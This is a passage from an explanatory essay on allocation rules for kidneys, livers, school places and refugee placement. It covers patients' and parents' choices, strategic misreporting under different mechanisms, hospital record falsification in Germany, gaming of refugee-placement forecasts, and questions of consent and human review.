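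A written target is easier to examine and criticise than a surgeon's private judgement. The patient group that objected in 2015 could use the five-year limit alone to predict the harm to younger people, before the algorithm had ranked anyone. Meredith learned how she was scored from a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, one of the researchers who exposed the cancer anomaly.

A mistake in a written formula applies to everyone, and officials may take years to correct it. Discretion can help the people a formula misses. In the UK, livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to hospitals, which choose the recipients themselves. PSC Support calls this a "lifeline" for some of its patients, because doctors can help people whom the national score leaves waiting. It wants hospitals to keep this power until a new score has proved fair. But patients at different hospitals may face different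 unwritten rules.

GeoMatch's trial also offers some evidence against the charge that employment targets push people into any job they can get quickly. The tool helped more refugees keep a job for six months, and it raised the share of cases in which an adult had an open-ended contract after three years by 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 8.4). Neither measure was in the trial's original plan, so the evidence is weaker than for the main result. Still, the increase in open-ended contracts suggests that the extra employment was not just a series of short, unstable jobs.

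A refugee with a permanent contract can still be badly paid or live far from everyone she knows. An agency could survey a random sample of refugees five years after arrival about their pay, health and friendships, and whether they would move if they could. If the places that did best on early employment also did best in the survey, the agency would have a much better reason to keep using early employment as a target.

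## Whether people's choices lead to good outcomes for them

A family's own ranking of places might reflect things that employment and survival figures leave out. Economists have seldom tested this, because they usually treat people's choices as the measure of what is good for them. For example, *Equilibrium Allocations Under Alternative Waitlist Designs* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2021) inferred which kidneys patients in the New York City area preferred from their decisions to accept an offer or wait. It then used those preferences to study different waiting list rules, an approach that can't show whether patients chose badly.

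To test whether people's choices lead to good outcomes for them, researchers need an outcome, such as years of life or exam results, that they measure separately from the choice. These outcomes capture only part of what is good for a person, so when people's choices don't improve them, people may have made a mistake or may have wanted something the outcome doesn't measure.

### Kidney patients who refuse an offer

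A US patient who is offered a donated kidney can refuse it without losing priority for the next one. Refusals are common. For 19% of donors, hospitals discarded at least one usable kidney, after nearly 1,900 patients on average had turned that donor's organs down. In *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2025) examined whether the option to refuse helps or harms patients' survival. They tracked 175,640 patients who joined the waiting list between 2000 and 2010, using records through February 2020.

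Their measure is life-years from transplantation. For patient i and kidney j,

life-years gained = M₁(i, j) − M₀(i),

where M₁ is the patient's median survival with that kidney and M₀ is their median survival without a transplant, both counted from the day of the transplant. If half of patients like Mr Cole would die within seven years without a transplant, and half within 16 years of receiving this kidney, the gain is nine years. The measure treats a year on dialysis as equal to a year with a working kidney, although the quality of life is lower on dialysis.

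Simply comparing people who accepted a kidney with people who refused would give the wrong answer, because someone who feels well on dialysis can more easily wait. The researchers therefore modelled three things together: whether a patient accepts a particular kidney, how long they would live with it, and how long they would live without a transplant. Traits missing from the records can affect all three.

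The researchers used two kinds of luck to separate the effects. First, patients with the same priority get different offers, depending on which donors happen to die after they join the list. Comparing these patients shows what a transplant does for people who would accept the offer. Second, when there have been many recent local donors, patients and their surgeons expect more offers and become choosier. Recent supply shouldn't affect how long someone lives with a given kidney, so the researchers could compare times of high and low supply to estimate how choosier patients differ from those who would accept almost any kidney.

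The table gives their results for patients who joined the list in 2005.

| Assignment of kidneys | Average life-years gained per transplant |
|---|---|
| Sickest patients first | 3.41 |
| Random | 7.54 |
| The list's priority rules, with no refusals | 8.05 |
| What really happened, with refusals | 9.29 |
| Best assignment using recorded traits | 11.04 |
| Best assignment using hidden traits as well | 14.08 |

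The priority rules alone would have added only half a year to the result of random assignment, and letting patients refuse a kidney added another 1.24 years. Patients were more likely to accept a kidney with a perfect tissue match, which lengthens median survival by more than two years. They also favoured younger donors, although the donor's age had no clear effect on survival.

A computer could have favoured tissue matches too, so the better evidence that patients' choices reflect private information comes from traits missing from the records. Among patients with similar records, the choosier ones would typically have lived longer without a transplant and gained less from one. When they refused a kidney, it could go to someone with more to gain. But patients' unrecorded reasons for accepting one kidney and refusing another had no clear relation to how long they lived with the kidney they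 accepted. Their choices seem to reflect how much they would gain from a transplant in general, but little about which kidney suits them beyond what the records show.

Surgeons may have made many of these choices. Agarwal and colleagues do not distinguish patients' own decisions from those that surgeons made for them, so their result supports choice with expert help more than choice by patients alone.

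A planner who assigned kidneys by recorded traits and allowed no refusals would still do better on this measure, at 11.04 years. That figure overstates what a real planner could achieve, because it assumes the planner knows in advance when every patient and kidney will arrive. The winner's curse may also have inflated the two highest figures. When the researchers used a different model, which ignores hidden traits, to choose the assignment and then evaluated it with their own model, the average was 11.75 years instead of 14.08.

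### The sickest or those who would gain most

Most of the possible gain, from 9.29 to 14.08 years, comes from changing who receives a kidney. Reassigning kidneys among the same recipients in the best possible way would achieve only 13% of it.

Healthier patients tend to gain the most from a transplant, because good health helps people survive on dialysis but helps them more after a transplant. Diabetes, for example, shortens median survival by about 1.5 years without a transplant and 3.6 years with one, so a diabetic patient gains about two years less than a similar patient without diabetes. Assigning kidneys to gain the most life-years would lower the share of recipients with diabetes from 33% to 28% and the share aged 60 or over from 27% to 17%. Giving kidneys to the sickest patients first would gain less than half as many life-years as assigning them at random.

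Agarwal and colleagues call this a dilemma for the planner, who must choose between the sickest patients and those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. Letting patients choose does not avoid the dilemma. In the simulation without refusals, 37% of recipients had diabetes, compared with 33% in reality. Because patients could refuse kidneys, some kidneys went to healthier people, although nobody had adopted that as a policy.

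### What New York parents look for in a school

Parents usually choose a school without the kind of expert advice a transplant surgeon gives a patient. The evidence they have is also harder to interpret, because a school's exam results depend on which pupils it admits as well as on how well it teaches them. Suppose pupils at North High average 80 points in maths and would have averaged 78 at a typical school, while pupils at South High average 65 but would have averaged 55 at a typical school. North has the stronger pupils, but it adds only two points to their scores, while South adds ten.

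*Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2017) examines which kind of school parents prefer, using the ranked lists of about 270,000 applicants to New York City high schools in the mid-2000s. The city used deferred acceptance and let applicants rank up to 12 programmes, so the 72% who listed fewer than 12 had no reason to misstate their preferences.

For each of 316 schools, the researchers estimated three things:

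- its popularity with different kinds of families;
- its peer quality, meaning how well its pupils would have done at an average school;
- its effectiveness, meaning how much it improved its pupils' results.

To estimate the schools' effectiveness, the researchers adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores. They also used the families' lists to adjust for differences missing from the records, since children whose parents seek out a particular school may be unusual in other ways. The city had broken ties by lottery at some schools, and the estimates correctly predicted how the lottery offers affected pupils' results. This supports the estimates, but the lotteries were too limited to reveal small errors.

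More popular schools were also more effective on average, because schools with stronger pupils tended to teach them better (a correlation of 0.59). But among schools with similar pupils, parents showed no preference for the more effective ones. This held for maths scores, graduation and college attendance, for richer and poorer families, and throughout four years of applications. For most outcomes, parents also did not favour schools that were especially good for children like their own.

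Compared with an average school, a family's first choice raised its child's maths score by only about 0.03 standard deviations, including the effect of how well the school suited that kind of child. If the family had ranked schools by their effect on maths scores, its first choice would have raised the score by 0.59 standard deviations. But only a few families could achieve this gain, because most would be turned away if everyone applied to the most effective schools. A different mix of pupils might also change how effective those schools were.

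### Did the parents make a mistake?

Parents may have wanted more from a school than higher test scores. In the New York data, they preferred schools with fewer violent incidents and more teachers with master's degrees. Earlier studies of parents' rankings agree that parents prefer schools close to home (Harris and Larsen, 2019). Some parents may also want their children to have high-achieving classmates for reasons unrelated to exams. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues accept these possibilities and say their findings don't show that parents choose irrationally.

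This reply has limits, because the researchers also measured graduation and college attendance, which many parents care about. A full defense of the choices would have to argue that the preferred schools had other benefits large enough to make up for the academic loss. Parents are also choosing on behalf of their children, and even a parent who knows what they want may not choose what is best for the child.

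Another explanation is that parents lacked information. The city's directory listed schools' exam pass and graduation rates, but its reports in those years had no measure of pupils' progress. Parents may have used the quality of a school's pupils as a clue to the quality of its teaching, which was reasonable because the two were correlated.

Parents responded only to the quality of a school's pupils. A school became more popular if it raised its average results by admitting stronger pupils, but not if it did so by teaching better. The study cannot determine whether parents wanted those classmates for their children or took them as a sign that the school was effective. Information about effectiveness could improve parents' choices if they were relying on that sign, but it might change very little if they wanted the classmates.

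### Refugees' preferences and the effects of placement

The varied rankings of the Ukrainian families in RUTH, the HIAS sponsorship system, were also hard to predict from the families' recorded traits. Farajzadeh and colleagues had difficulty even with a prediction problem much simpler than modelling the families' full preferences. This could be because the families knew things about themselves that their files did not contain, but any model would struggle to learn from about 85 rankings. The researchers leave the effect of preferences on employment to future work.

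Many countries distribute refugees among regions by quota, so researchers can compare similar refugees whom officials sent to different places without giving them a choice. In their report on the Swiss trial, Bansak and colleagues cite many such studies, which find that initial placement can have large and lasting effects on employment and earnings.

These findings show only that a bad placement harms refugees, whoever chooses it. They don't establish that officials should make the decision, or that refugees should have to stay where officials send them. A rule against moving will raise employment only if officials choose better job markets than the ones refugees would move to. That is doubtful where officials place people by quota and know little about them, but more plausible where refugees would otherwise gather in a city with cheap housing and few jobs. To compare officials' choices with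 refugees' own, researchers would need to know where the refugees would have gone if allowed to choose.

### Applicants who overestimate their chances

Even under a strategy-proof rule, people who know what they want can still choose badly if they misjudge what they can get. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*. A family has to find out about schools before it can list them, and it will stop looking once it feels sure of a place.

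A simplified version of their argument shows the effect. Let p be the chance that a family gets a place at one of the schools already on its list. Let g be what it would gain from having one more school to fall back on, and let c be the cost of finding and visiting that school. Looking further is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × g > c.

In Chile, which uses deferred acceptance nationwide, the average applicant with some risk of getting no place believed their chance of a place was 76%, when it was really 44%. Suppose adding another school is worth 100 to a family that would otherwise get no place, and finding that school takes effort equivalent to 40. The family expects a benefit of only 24, so it stops looking and submits a list that is truthful but too short. The real expected benefit is 56, which is more than the effort.

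These beliefs come from an education ministry survey of 48,929 applicants, taken after they had applied but before they knew the results. Even applicants with almost no chance of a place put their chances at nearly 70% on average. Only 17% said they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well. The most common reason for not listing more schools, given by 35%, was that they expected to get into one already on the list. Only 13% of the families contacted completed the survey, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone.

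The mistake mattered to families. While 69% said they would be satisfied with the last school on their list, only 12% said the same about getting no place.

### What a personal warning changed

The ministry began to warn applicants whose lists were risky. The software worked as follows:

1. It took the applications submitted so far, or the previous year's when the process had just opened.
2. It drew a simulated set of applicants from these, gave them lottery numbers and ran the match. It repeated this 500 times.
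3. When a family submitted a list, it used the results to estimate the chance that none of the listed schools would have a place.
4. If that chance was above 30%, a message warned the family that there were not enough seats and suggested adding schools. The family could still submit the list as it was.

Families with a 29% predicted risk of getting no place are much like those with a 31% risk, but only the second group saw the warning. By comparing families just above and below the cutoff, Arteaga and colleagues estimated that the warning caused about 22% to add at least one school. These families reduced their risk of getting no place by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%, and their children attended schools that raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more. More than half of the reduction in risk came from schools with spare seats, so most of it did not come at other children's expense.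 Among families who got a place, those who had seen the warning were about as likely to take it up as those who hadn't, which suggests that they hadn't added schools they didn't want.

The personal forecast seems to have been essential. In 2016 the ministry had tried telling families that longer lists improved their chances, or that good applications usually had at least five schools, but neither message worked. Requiring families to list more schools without explaining why also worked poorly, because many did not enrol where they were placed.

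A similar warning in New Haven, Connecticut, led about 14% of applicants near the cutoff to add schools, and those who did reduced their risk by 42%. One of the researchers, Christopher Neilson, had an interest in the warnings' success because he founded the organisation that ran them in Chile with the ministry. But the results come from official records, and a randomised test of an extra WhatsApp warning in Chile also led families to add schools.

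Families' mistaken beliefs about their chances of admission can also mislead the people who choose an allocation rule. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman, 2020) found that, given the mistakes families made, switching to deferred acceptance would make them better off. An analyst who assumed that families knew their chances would have concluded the opposite.

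### Giving the forecast to the person who chooses

Chile's warnings use predictions to inform a family's choice, while GeoMatch uses them to recommend a placement to an official. Informing the choice makes sense when the institution and the person choosing each know something the other does not. In Chile, the ministry can see how many children are applying to every school, and a family knows whether its daughter could cope with a long bus ride.

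Acharya and colleagues take the same approach in suggesting that refugees see their job forecasts before ranking places. Other systems could do this too. A kidney patient could see how long similar people usually wait for a better offer, and New York parents could see how much each school improves the results of children like theirs.

The Chilean warnings were about the chance of getting a place, so the results don't show that all such advice would work. Arteaga and colleagues note that experiments with information about the schools themselves have had mixed results, and some found no effect. They suggest that a family confident of a place may see little reason to investigate another school, even a good one. Information about quality can also lead many families to apply to the same few schools, whereas a warning about risk doesn't steer them towards any particular school.

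Whoever designs the advice also influences the choice. Chile's ministry had to decide how much risk justified a warning. A refugee agency that showed families only employment forecasts might lead them to give jobs more weight. Still, a family can ignore a forecast it has good reason to think is wrong, which it can't do when the forecast determines where it will live.

Advice works best when one person's better choice leaves room for others, as when Chilean families found schools with empty seats. There are no spare kidneys, so while a forecast can help a patient decide whether to accept an offer, someone still has to decide which patient receives the offer first.

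## How applicants and institutions respond to the rule

A system that acts on what people report can give them a reason to report something else, so the data it receives in use may differ from the data its designers studied. Chilean families changed their lists when the ministry warned them about their chances. Families elsewhere have worked out their chances themselves, and some hospitals have falsified the records used to decide who gets an organ.

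### What some Boston parents knew

Boston's old rule gave each school's seats first to children who had listed it as their first choice, and only then to those who had listed it second. In October 2003, the West Zone Parent Group, which met to discuss school assignment, recommended that parents either put a school with seats to spare at the top of the list or list a popular school first and a less popular, "safe" one second. The city's website later gave parents the numbers they needed to do this by publishing how many seats each school had and how many families had listed it first, second and third.

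The second tactic avoids a mistake that researchers can detect without knowing a family's true preferences. If more children list a school first than it has seats, it fills in the first round and nobody who lists it second can get in. Listing it second can also do harm, because the child's third choice may fill up in the second round. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that 2,910 of 15,135 students (19%) had listed two such schools as their top two choices. Of these, 782 ended up without a place, including 63 who would have got into a school on their list if they had left out their second choice.

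Sixty-three children is a small number for a city of that size, but the count covers only one visible mistake and one simple way of correcting it. It leaves out families that wanted a popular school and would have got in, but listed a safe school first out of caution. The researchers couldn't tell whether parents misunderstood the rule or didn't know which schools were popular. The distinction hardly matters for choosing a rule, because deferred acceptance protects families from both errors.

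### Why honest families lose priority

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) modeled the Boston rule with honest families, who list their true preferences, and strategic families, who submit whatever list gets them the best school given everyone else's lists. They proved that the possible outcomes are exactly the stable assignments of an altered problem in which honest students lose priority to strategic ones.

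The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Boston rule looks at a school's position on a child's list before it looks at priority. That is how student 2 lost the seat at school b in the earlier example.
2. An honest student therefore keeps her full priority only at her favourite school. A strategic student can keep it at any school by listing that school first.
3. We can write a new priority order for each school. Strategic students and the honest students who like the school best come first, in their usual order. Honest students who rank it second come next, then those who rank it third, and so on.
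4. Suppose a strategic student wants a seat that went to someone below her in this new order. She could have had it by listing that school first, so her list was not her best one. Once every strategic family has chosen well, nobody has justified envy under the new order.
5. The new order moves strategic students up relative to honest ones and never down. The best stable assignment under it therefore suits every strategic student at least as well as deferred acceptance would.

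Honest students can do better or worse under this rule than under deferred acceptance. But in this model, a strategic family never gains when an honest one learns to act strategically, which may explain why informed parents would share their tactics only within their own circle.

The theorem assumes that every school ranks all children in a strict order. When lotteries break ties instead, honesty can be an advantage, as Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm show in *Playing on a Level Field* (2020). Suppose Ann and Ben both value school A at 100, school B at 60 and any other school at 0. A has one seat left, and a lottery will decide between them if both list it first. B admits anyone who lists it first but has no seats left for second choices. If both list A first, each can expect 50. If Ben knows that Ann will honestly list A first, he does better to list B first and get a certain 60, and Ann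 gets A, worth 100 to her. If each knew the other was strategic, neither could count on the other to list B first.

Ann gains only because Ben knows she is honest. Babaioff and colleagues therefore apply the result mainly to groups, such as a neighbourhood whose parents are known for listing their true preferences. In their large simulated markets, a steady share of students would rather be honest and another steady share strategic. The field studies they review also give mixed results. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona, both honest and strategic families did better under the Boston rule than they would have under deferred acceptance, and in Cambridge strategic families gained more. Data from one Beijing neighbourhood favoured honest families, and students in Amsterdam would have done better under deferred acceptance.

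A second complication arises when families can choose between school districts. *Multi-District School Choice* (Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a strategic student gains when an honest one becomes strategic. The honest student's first choice is a school in the next district, which uses the Boston rule. If she applied there honestly, her first choice would reject her and her second choice would already be full, so she stays in her own district and takes a seat that the strategic student wanted. Once she learns to list her second choice first, she goes to the other district, and the strategic student gets the seat.

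A strategic student may even want her own district to adopt deferred acceptance, though this may be rare. These results weaken the claim that the Boston rule always rewards strategic families at the expense of honest ones. But parents still have to guess what other parents will do, which is the rule's basic fault.

### Misreporting when honesty is safe

Deferred acceptance removes applicants' reason to misreport their preferences, but some still do. The clearest field evidence comes from Israel, where graduates apply for advanced degrees in psychology through a form of deferred acceptance introduced in 2014. Some programmes offer the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two versions separately. The scholarships are prestigious, unconditional and worth up to 90,000 shekels a year (about $23,000), so almost nobody could prefer the version without one.

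Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant ranked the funded place below the unfunded one or left it out. Every email from the system had advised applicants to rank truthfully, and nobody else could see their lists. The most common reasons they gave interviewers were that their chances were slim or that they hoped to improve their odds of admission. Only 29 of the 53 respondents who had submitted such a list admitted it, so surveys that ask people whether they misreported will tend to understate the problem.

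Misreporting was twice as common among applicants whom no department would accept on any terms. Those applicants lost nothing by misreporting, but others who misreported lost scholarships they would have won by reporting truthfully.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested 1,714 US medical students just after they had submitted their real lists for the residency match. The students ranked five imaginary hospital programmes, knowing that a place at each would earn them a gift card worth between $7.50 and $50. The exercise used the same procedure as the real match, so the best strategy was to rank the programmes by the value of their cards. Even so, 23.3% ranked them differently. These students earned $18.20 on average, against $22.80 for the rest, partly because students with low test scores in the exercise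 both earned less and misreported more.

Researchers disagree about why applicants misreport their preferences. One explanation is that people carry over a habit from ordinary applications, where it makes sense to aim for what you can get. The experiment supports this. The computer assigned test scores at random, and students who drew low scores misreported more often (28.6% in the second-lowest tenth, 14.0% in the second-highest). But students with low scores also had less to lose from a bad list, so some may have taken less care.

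People may also rank a realistic option first to avoid the disappointment of missing their first choice, even if they understand the rule. Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked a random half of the students where they expected to end up before they ranked the programmes, which should have strengthened the fear of disappointment. It made no difference, though the prompt was mild. Distrust of the organisers explains little, since 97.3% of the students trusted them to run the match honestly.

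Learning how the procedure works does not seem to be enough to teach people that honest ranking is safe. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024), three-quarters of the people who studied the steps of deferred acceptance could then work out an assignment without a mistake. But the group scored 56% on a test of whether honesty was safe, compared with 54% for people who had learned almost nothing about the procedure. The score rose to 71% with a different explanation, which told participants that other people's lists determine which prizes they can get, and that the computer then gives them whichever of those they ranked highest. Honest ranking rose less, from 48% with almost no information to 59% with this explanation. People who scored above roughly 75 to 80% on the test nearly always ranked honestly, but they may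 have been more careful to begin with.

Parents are no more likely than students to rank schools truthfully. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, paid 324 parents according to which of seven invented schools they got. Only 26% of those under deferred acceptance ranked all seven truthfully, far below the medical students' rate, partly because a list of seven offers more ways to depart from the truth. None of their false lists earned a parent more money, and most changed nothing. Under a rule that minimises the sum of everyone's ranks, 6% of false lists increased the parent's payment, and more of them did harm. These results are a good argument for deferred acceptance even if half the families ignore the advice to be honest, because the rule limits how much their mistakes hurt them.

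A rule that gives applicants no reason to misstate their preferences does not guarantee that their lists record what they want. The New York study of school effectiveness relied on lists from families under such a rule, and some of them probably misstated their preferences anyway. If parents leave out excellent schools because they expect a rejection, a researcher will underestimate how much they care about excellence.

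### Falsified records in German liver transplants

Hospitals know more than families about how a ranking works, and they fill in the forms. Germany ranks liver patients by MELD, a score that uses three blood measures. Dialysis lowers one of them, creatinine, so a patient's blood can look healthier than it should. The score corrects for this by setting creatinine at 4.0 for anyone who has had at least two dialysis sessions in the past week, according to *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics*.

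With that correction, falsely reporting that a patient was on dialysis could raise her score substantially. The patient in the earlier example, with a creatinine of 1.2, scored 20. If her hospital reported that she was on dialysis, she would score 32 with the same blood samples.

False reports of this kind by hospitals came to light in 2012. Prosecutors accused a senior transplant doctor in Göttingen of falsely telling Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany and seven other countries, that patients were on dialysis. In Leipzig, auditors found manipulated data for 38 liver patients from 2010 and 2011, according to the state medical association, the Sächsische Landesärztekammer. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that university hospitals in Munich and Münster were also suspected, and that Münster rejected the allegations.

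Auditors found smaller breaches at 15 of the country's 24 liver centres but did not suspect deliberate falsification there. If they had treated every wrong entry as fraud, they would have accused most of the centres.

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen doctor with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter and three of bodily injury resulting in death, according to Yamamoto's commentary on the acquittal (2020). The trial court acquitted the doctor, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017, holding that breaking the medical association's allocation guidelines was not in itself a crime. The harm is hard to prosecute by other means because it is rarely possible to show which of the people who lost a place further down the waiting list would have lived.

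Germany relied on inspection instead. Since August 2012 auditors have been able to visit any centre without notice, and by 2015 they had checked all 126 transplant programmes (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2015). They found clear breaches in liver transplantation at four centres. Verrel (2020) points out that this first round is especially informative because most of the transplants took place before anyone expected a check. The *Tätigkeitsbericht 2020/2021* (2021) of the auditing bodies, the Prüfungskommission and Überwachungskommission, gave a wholly positive account of their work on transplants from 2016 to 2018. These bodies were judging their own work, so their account is not the best evidence, but the contrast with 2010 and 2011 is what one would expect if the checks deterred fraud.

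The scandal could well have also put people off donating organs. Germany had about 14 donors per million people until 2011 and only 10.4 in 2015, according to Ritschl in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality*. The timing alone doesn't prove that the scandal caused the drop.

### Changing the treatment instead of the record

A hospital can also raise a patient's rank without lying, by changing the patient's treatment. In October 2018 the US network replaced its three urgency levels for adult heart patients with six, which depend largely on the treatment a patient is receiving. A patient with a balloon pump, a device that doctors thread into the main artery to help the heart, normally qualifies for the second-highest level, while one who receives only intravenous heart drugs usually ranks lower. After the change, hospitals used balloon pumps far more often for patients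 waiting for a heart.

Every such report can be accurate, because the patient really does have the pump. The rule used the treatment as a sign of how ill someone was, but the treatment became a less reliable sign once it also determined the patient's place in the queue. Some of these patients may have needed a pump anyway, but others probably took on the risks of an invasive device to improve their rank. A doctor who refused to use pumps this way would have put her own patients behind those of less scrupulous colleagues.

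Auditors can catch a false dialysis report, but they will find nothing wrong with a balloon pump that a doctor can justify. When doctors adapt to the rule lawfully, the remedy is to change the rule, for example by giving more weight to measurements that doctors take before they choose a treatment.

School admissions show the same difference. Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang cite an estimate that between 7.8% and 12% of high school pupils in Berkeley, California, lived outside the district and attended unofficially. Some American parents have gone to prison for giving a false address. Other families move to get into a better district, which is legal but expensive. A rule that stops only false addresses may leave the advantage with families who can afford to move.

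### What a refugee could gain by misreporting

There is no evidence yet that refugees game algorithms that place them to maximise employment, but an example shows who could. Suppose two towns have one slot each, X in a French-speaking area and Y in a German-speaking one. Bashir has a 50% chance of finding work in X and a 30% chance in Y, a difference of 20 percentage points. Amira speaks some German but wants to live in X.

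| What Amira reports | Her forecast in X | Her forecast in Y | Advantage of X | Who gets X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 40% | 35% | 5 points | Bashir |
| A welding certificate she doesn't have | 60% | 55% | 5 points | Bashir |
| French she doesn't speak | 70% | 35% | 35 points | Amira |
| No German | 40% | 10% | 30 points | Amira |

An applicant who wants to be placed in town X gains nothing by exaggerating a skill that is useful everywhere, because the optimiser compares towns. She gains by claiming a skill that matters only in X, such as French, or by hiding one that matters only in Y, such as German. Either lie lowers the expected number of jobs from 0.85 to 0.70. If she falsely claims to speak French, the software will forecast 1.00, and someone may notice the shortfall. If she hides her German, it will correctly forecast 0.70, so checking the accuracy of its forecasts would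 not reveal the lie.

Applicants can influence their placement more by reporting family ties or health needs, because these can override the optimiser. If a family names a cousin in X, the agency may have to send them there whatever the forecasts are. The same is true of a condition that only one city's hospital can treat. A woman who fears a relative in Y has good reason to conceal that he exists, since reporting him could get her sent there. Many such claims are true and urgent, so an agency that demands too much proof will hurt the people the exceptions are for.

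Refugees can also accept a placement and then leave, which is easiest for those with savings or friends elsewhere. The slot they leave may have been one that another family wanted. If they find work after moving and the agency credits those jobs to the original location, the model will overestimate refugees' chances of finding work there.

Refugees in the Swiss trial had little scope to respond to the rule. They did not know which kind of recommendation they had received, they were legally tied to their canton, and they never met the officers, who worked from the asylum register. The trial excluded cases with a legal claim to a particular canton, and GeoMatch had no detectable effect on how many people moved.

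Bansak and colleagues measured what the tool achieves when nobody changes their behavior in response to it. They expect larger gains from models that also use education, work history and language skills. Those are also the facts that refugees could most easily distort, so some of the improvement might disappear once people learned how the tool used this information.

### Why the model gets worse

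Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. A model sorts people by their reported traits, and people change those traits or reports to get a better result. Suppose that in the old records, when nobody had a reason to lie about their French, 60% of French speakers sent to Geneva found work, compared with 30% of other people. An agency then starts to favour French speakers for Geneva, and for every real speaker, one other person falsely claims to speak French. Only 45% of the people who say they speak French now find work there, although the model still forecasts 60%.

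Retraining the model on new records would correct the forecast to 45%, but it wouldn't restore the lost information. The forecast would be too low for real French speakers, and some would lose their places in Geneva to people the model had once ranked below them. If everyone claimed French, the agency couldn't use the answer to identify French speakers.

The pandemic also weakened GeoMatch's forecasts, but that disruption was unrelated to the tool, so the old patterns could return or the models could learn new ones. When people respond to the model itself, they can change their behavior again each time it is retrained.

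### Designs that limit gaming

The simplest protection is to use facts that someone else can check. A laboratory can report blood results directly, and Swiss employers, rather than refugees, report who has a job. A short test can show that Amira speaks French but can't prove that she doesn't speak German, so a planner should be wary of any rule that rewards people for lacking a skill. Requiring proof also disadvantages the many refugees who fled without their diplomas. Age and nationality are easier to verify, but a model that relies on them treats people according to their group.

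Where checking everything would cost too much, an agency can audit a sample. If auditors catch a lie with probability q, its benefit is G and the penalty is P, lying pays on average when

(1 − q) × G > q × P.

With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than nine times the benefit to deter a false report. No penalty could deter a patient who will die without a liver, so audits and sanctions make more sense for hospitals, which have a licence and a reputation to lose. Audits also work only if the rules clearly define a false report, as the Göttingen case showed.

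The third protection is a rule that makes it safe to tell the truth, but it covers only some of what people report. Acharya and colleagues' mechanism, which sets an employment floor, is strategy-proof for preferences, meaning that a family cannot gain by misreporting how it ranks places. But the family's employment forecasts still affect which places are open to it, so it may gain by lying about its skills. For example, falsely claiming to speak French may raise its forecast in Geneva enough to pass the floor there. The mechanism does weaken one motive for such lies, since a refugee who can ask for X has less need to hide her German to get there.

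## Who may set the objective, and what consent is owed

Most refugees cannot ask for a particular town and have no say in the placement system's objective. Some people think the responsible authority should choose the objective, because it has to answer for everyone the decision affects. Others think the people affected should choose it together, through votes, consultation or seats on the body that writes the rule. Still others care less about who sets the objective than about whether each person may refuse the result.

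A right to refuse only limits what the system may do to someone who disagrees, so it can't replace a decision about the objective. An optimiser may give one family a worse place so that another gets a better one, and no single family can settle whether that trade is right.

### Switzerland's decision

In the Swiss trial of GeoMatch, the State Secretariat for Migration chose the target, how to combine family members and which personal facts the models could use. Bansak and colleagues report that the Secretariat's board authorised the trial and that a working group representing the cantons was consulted on the design, but they mention no consultation of refugees. As in ordinary Swiss placement, refugees' wishes counted only in narrow legal exceptions, such as close family ties or health needs.

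Stanford's ethics board waived informed consent because the experiment was part of routine placement and the analysis used administrative records. ETH Zurich's ethics commission accepted Stanford's approval, and a committee at Dartmouth also approved the study.

The case for waiving consent depends on the fact that Switzerland would have sent all these people to a canton anyway, by a nearly random procedure and without meeting them. Nobody could have chosen to stay unplaced, so asking them to consent to placement would have given them no real choice. Officers could also override any recommendation.

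Bansak and colleagues also argue from what refugees would have agreed to. The GeoMatch group did at least as well at almost every level of employment, so a refugee who knew nothing about her own circumstances would have had reason to prefer its job prospects. That argument is fair for jobs, but she might have preferred a third procedure that asked her where she wanted to live. Having a good reason to agree is also different from agreeing, which is why a surgeon has to ask a conscious patient even when any sensible person would say yes.

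The main objection is that the risk fell on people with few options. Refugees can't vote in Swiss federal elections, and the law restricts moves to another canton. The models did not detectably help people placed in 2020 and 2021, but if the models had harmed them, they would have lived with the effects for years.

The fact that placement happens anyway explains why refugees had no veto over being placed, but they could still have had a choice between the two procedures. The Secretariat could have let anyone decline GeoMatch and take a canton from the random draw. Offering that choice would have been harder because officers worked from a register and never met the refugees, and the results would have been less representative if the people who declined differed from the rest. Telling everyone about the trial afterwards would have avoided both problems. US federal research rules allow a board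 to waive consent when the risk is minimal and asking is impracticable, and they provide for such later notice where appropriate.

### What an officer's approval adds

Agencies that use these tools often present human approval as a safeguard. The Swiss trial is unusually good evidence of how well this safeguard works, because officers reviewed optimised and random recommendations without knowing which were which. They followed about 97% of both. If their review had caught placements with poor job prospects, they would have rejected more of the random ones.

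The officers weren't necessarily careless, since the register held little information about each person. When they approved a placement, they could notice that a sister in Lucerne had been overlooked, but they couldn't detect a bad forecast. Nobody had asked them to judge whether employment was the right aim.

An officer can check a recommendation properly only if she has information the software lacks and the time and authority to act on it. The Swiss job-centre caseworkers of 2005 were in that position because they met their clients, and they ignored the software so thoroughly that it had no effect. An override rate, high or low, is weak evidence of success or failure until someone checks whether the overrides made people better off. An agency could also test officers by adding a few deliberately poor recommendations to the queue, then correct any they miss before the family moves.

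### When people can say no

Other schemes let people decide whether to take part, or let them turn down what they are offered.

| Scheme | Did people join by choice? | What happens to someone who declines? |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss trial | No | They can contest the canton only if it splits the family |
| RUTH | Yes | The family waits in the queue for a city it prefers |
| Re:Match | Yes | The household doesn't move under the scheme |
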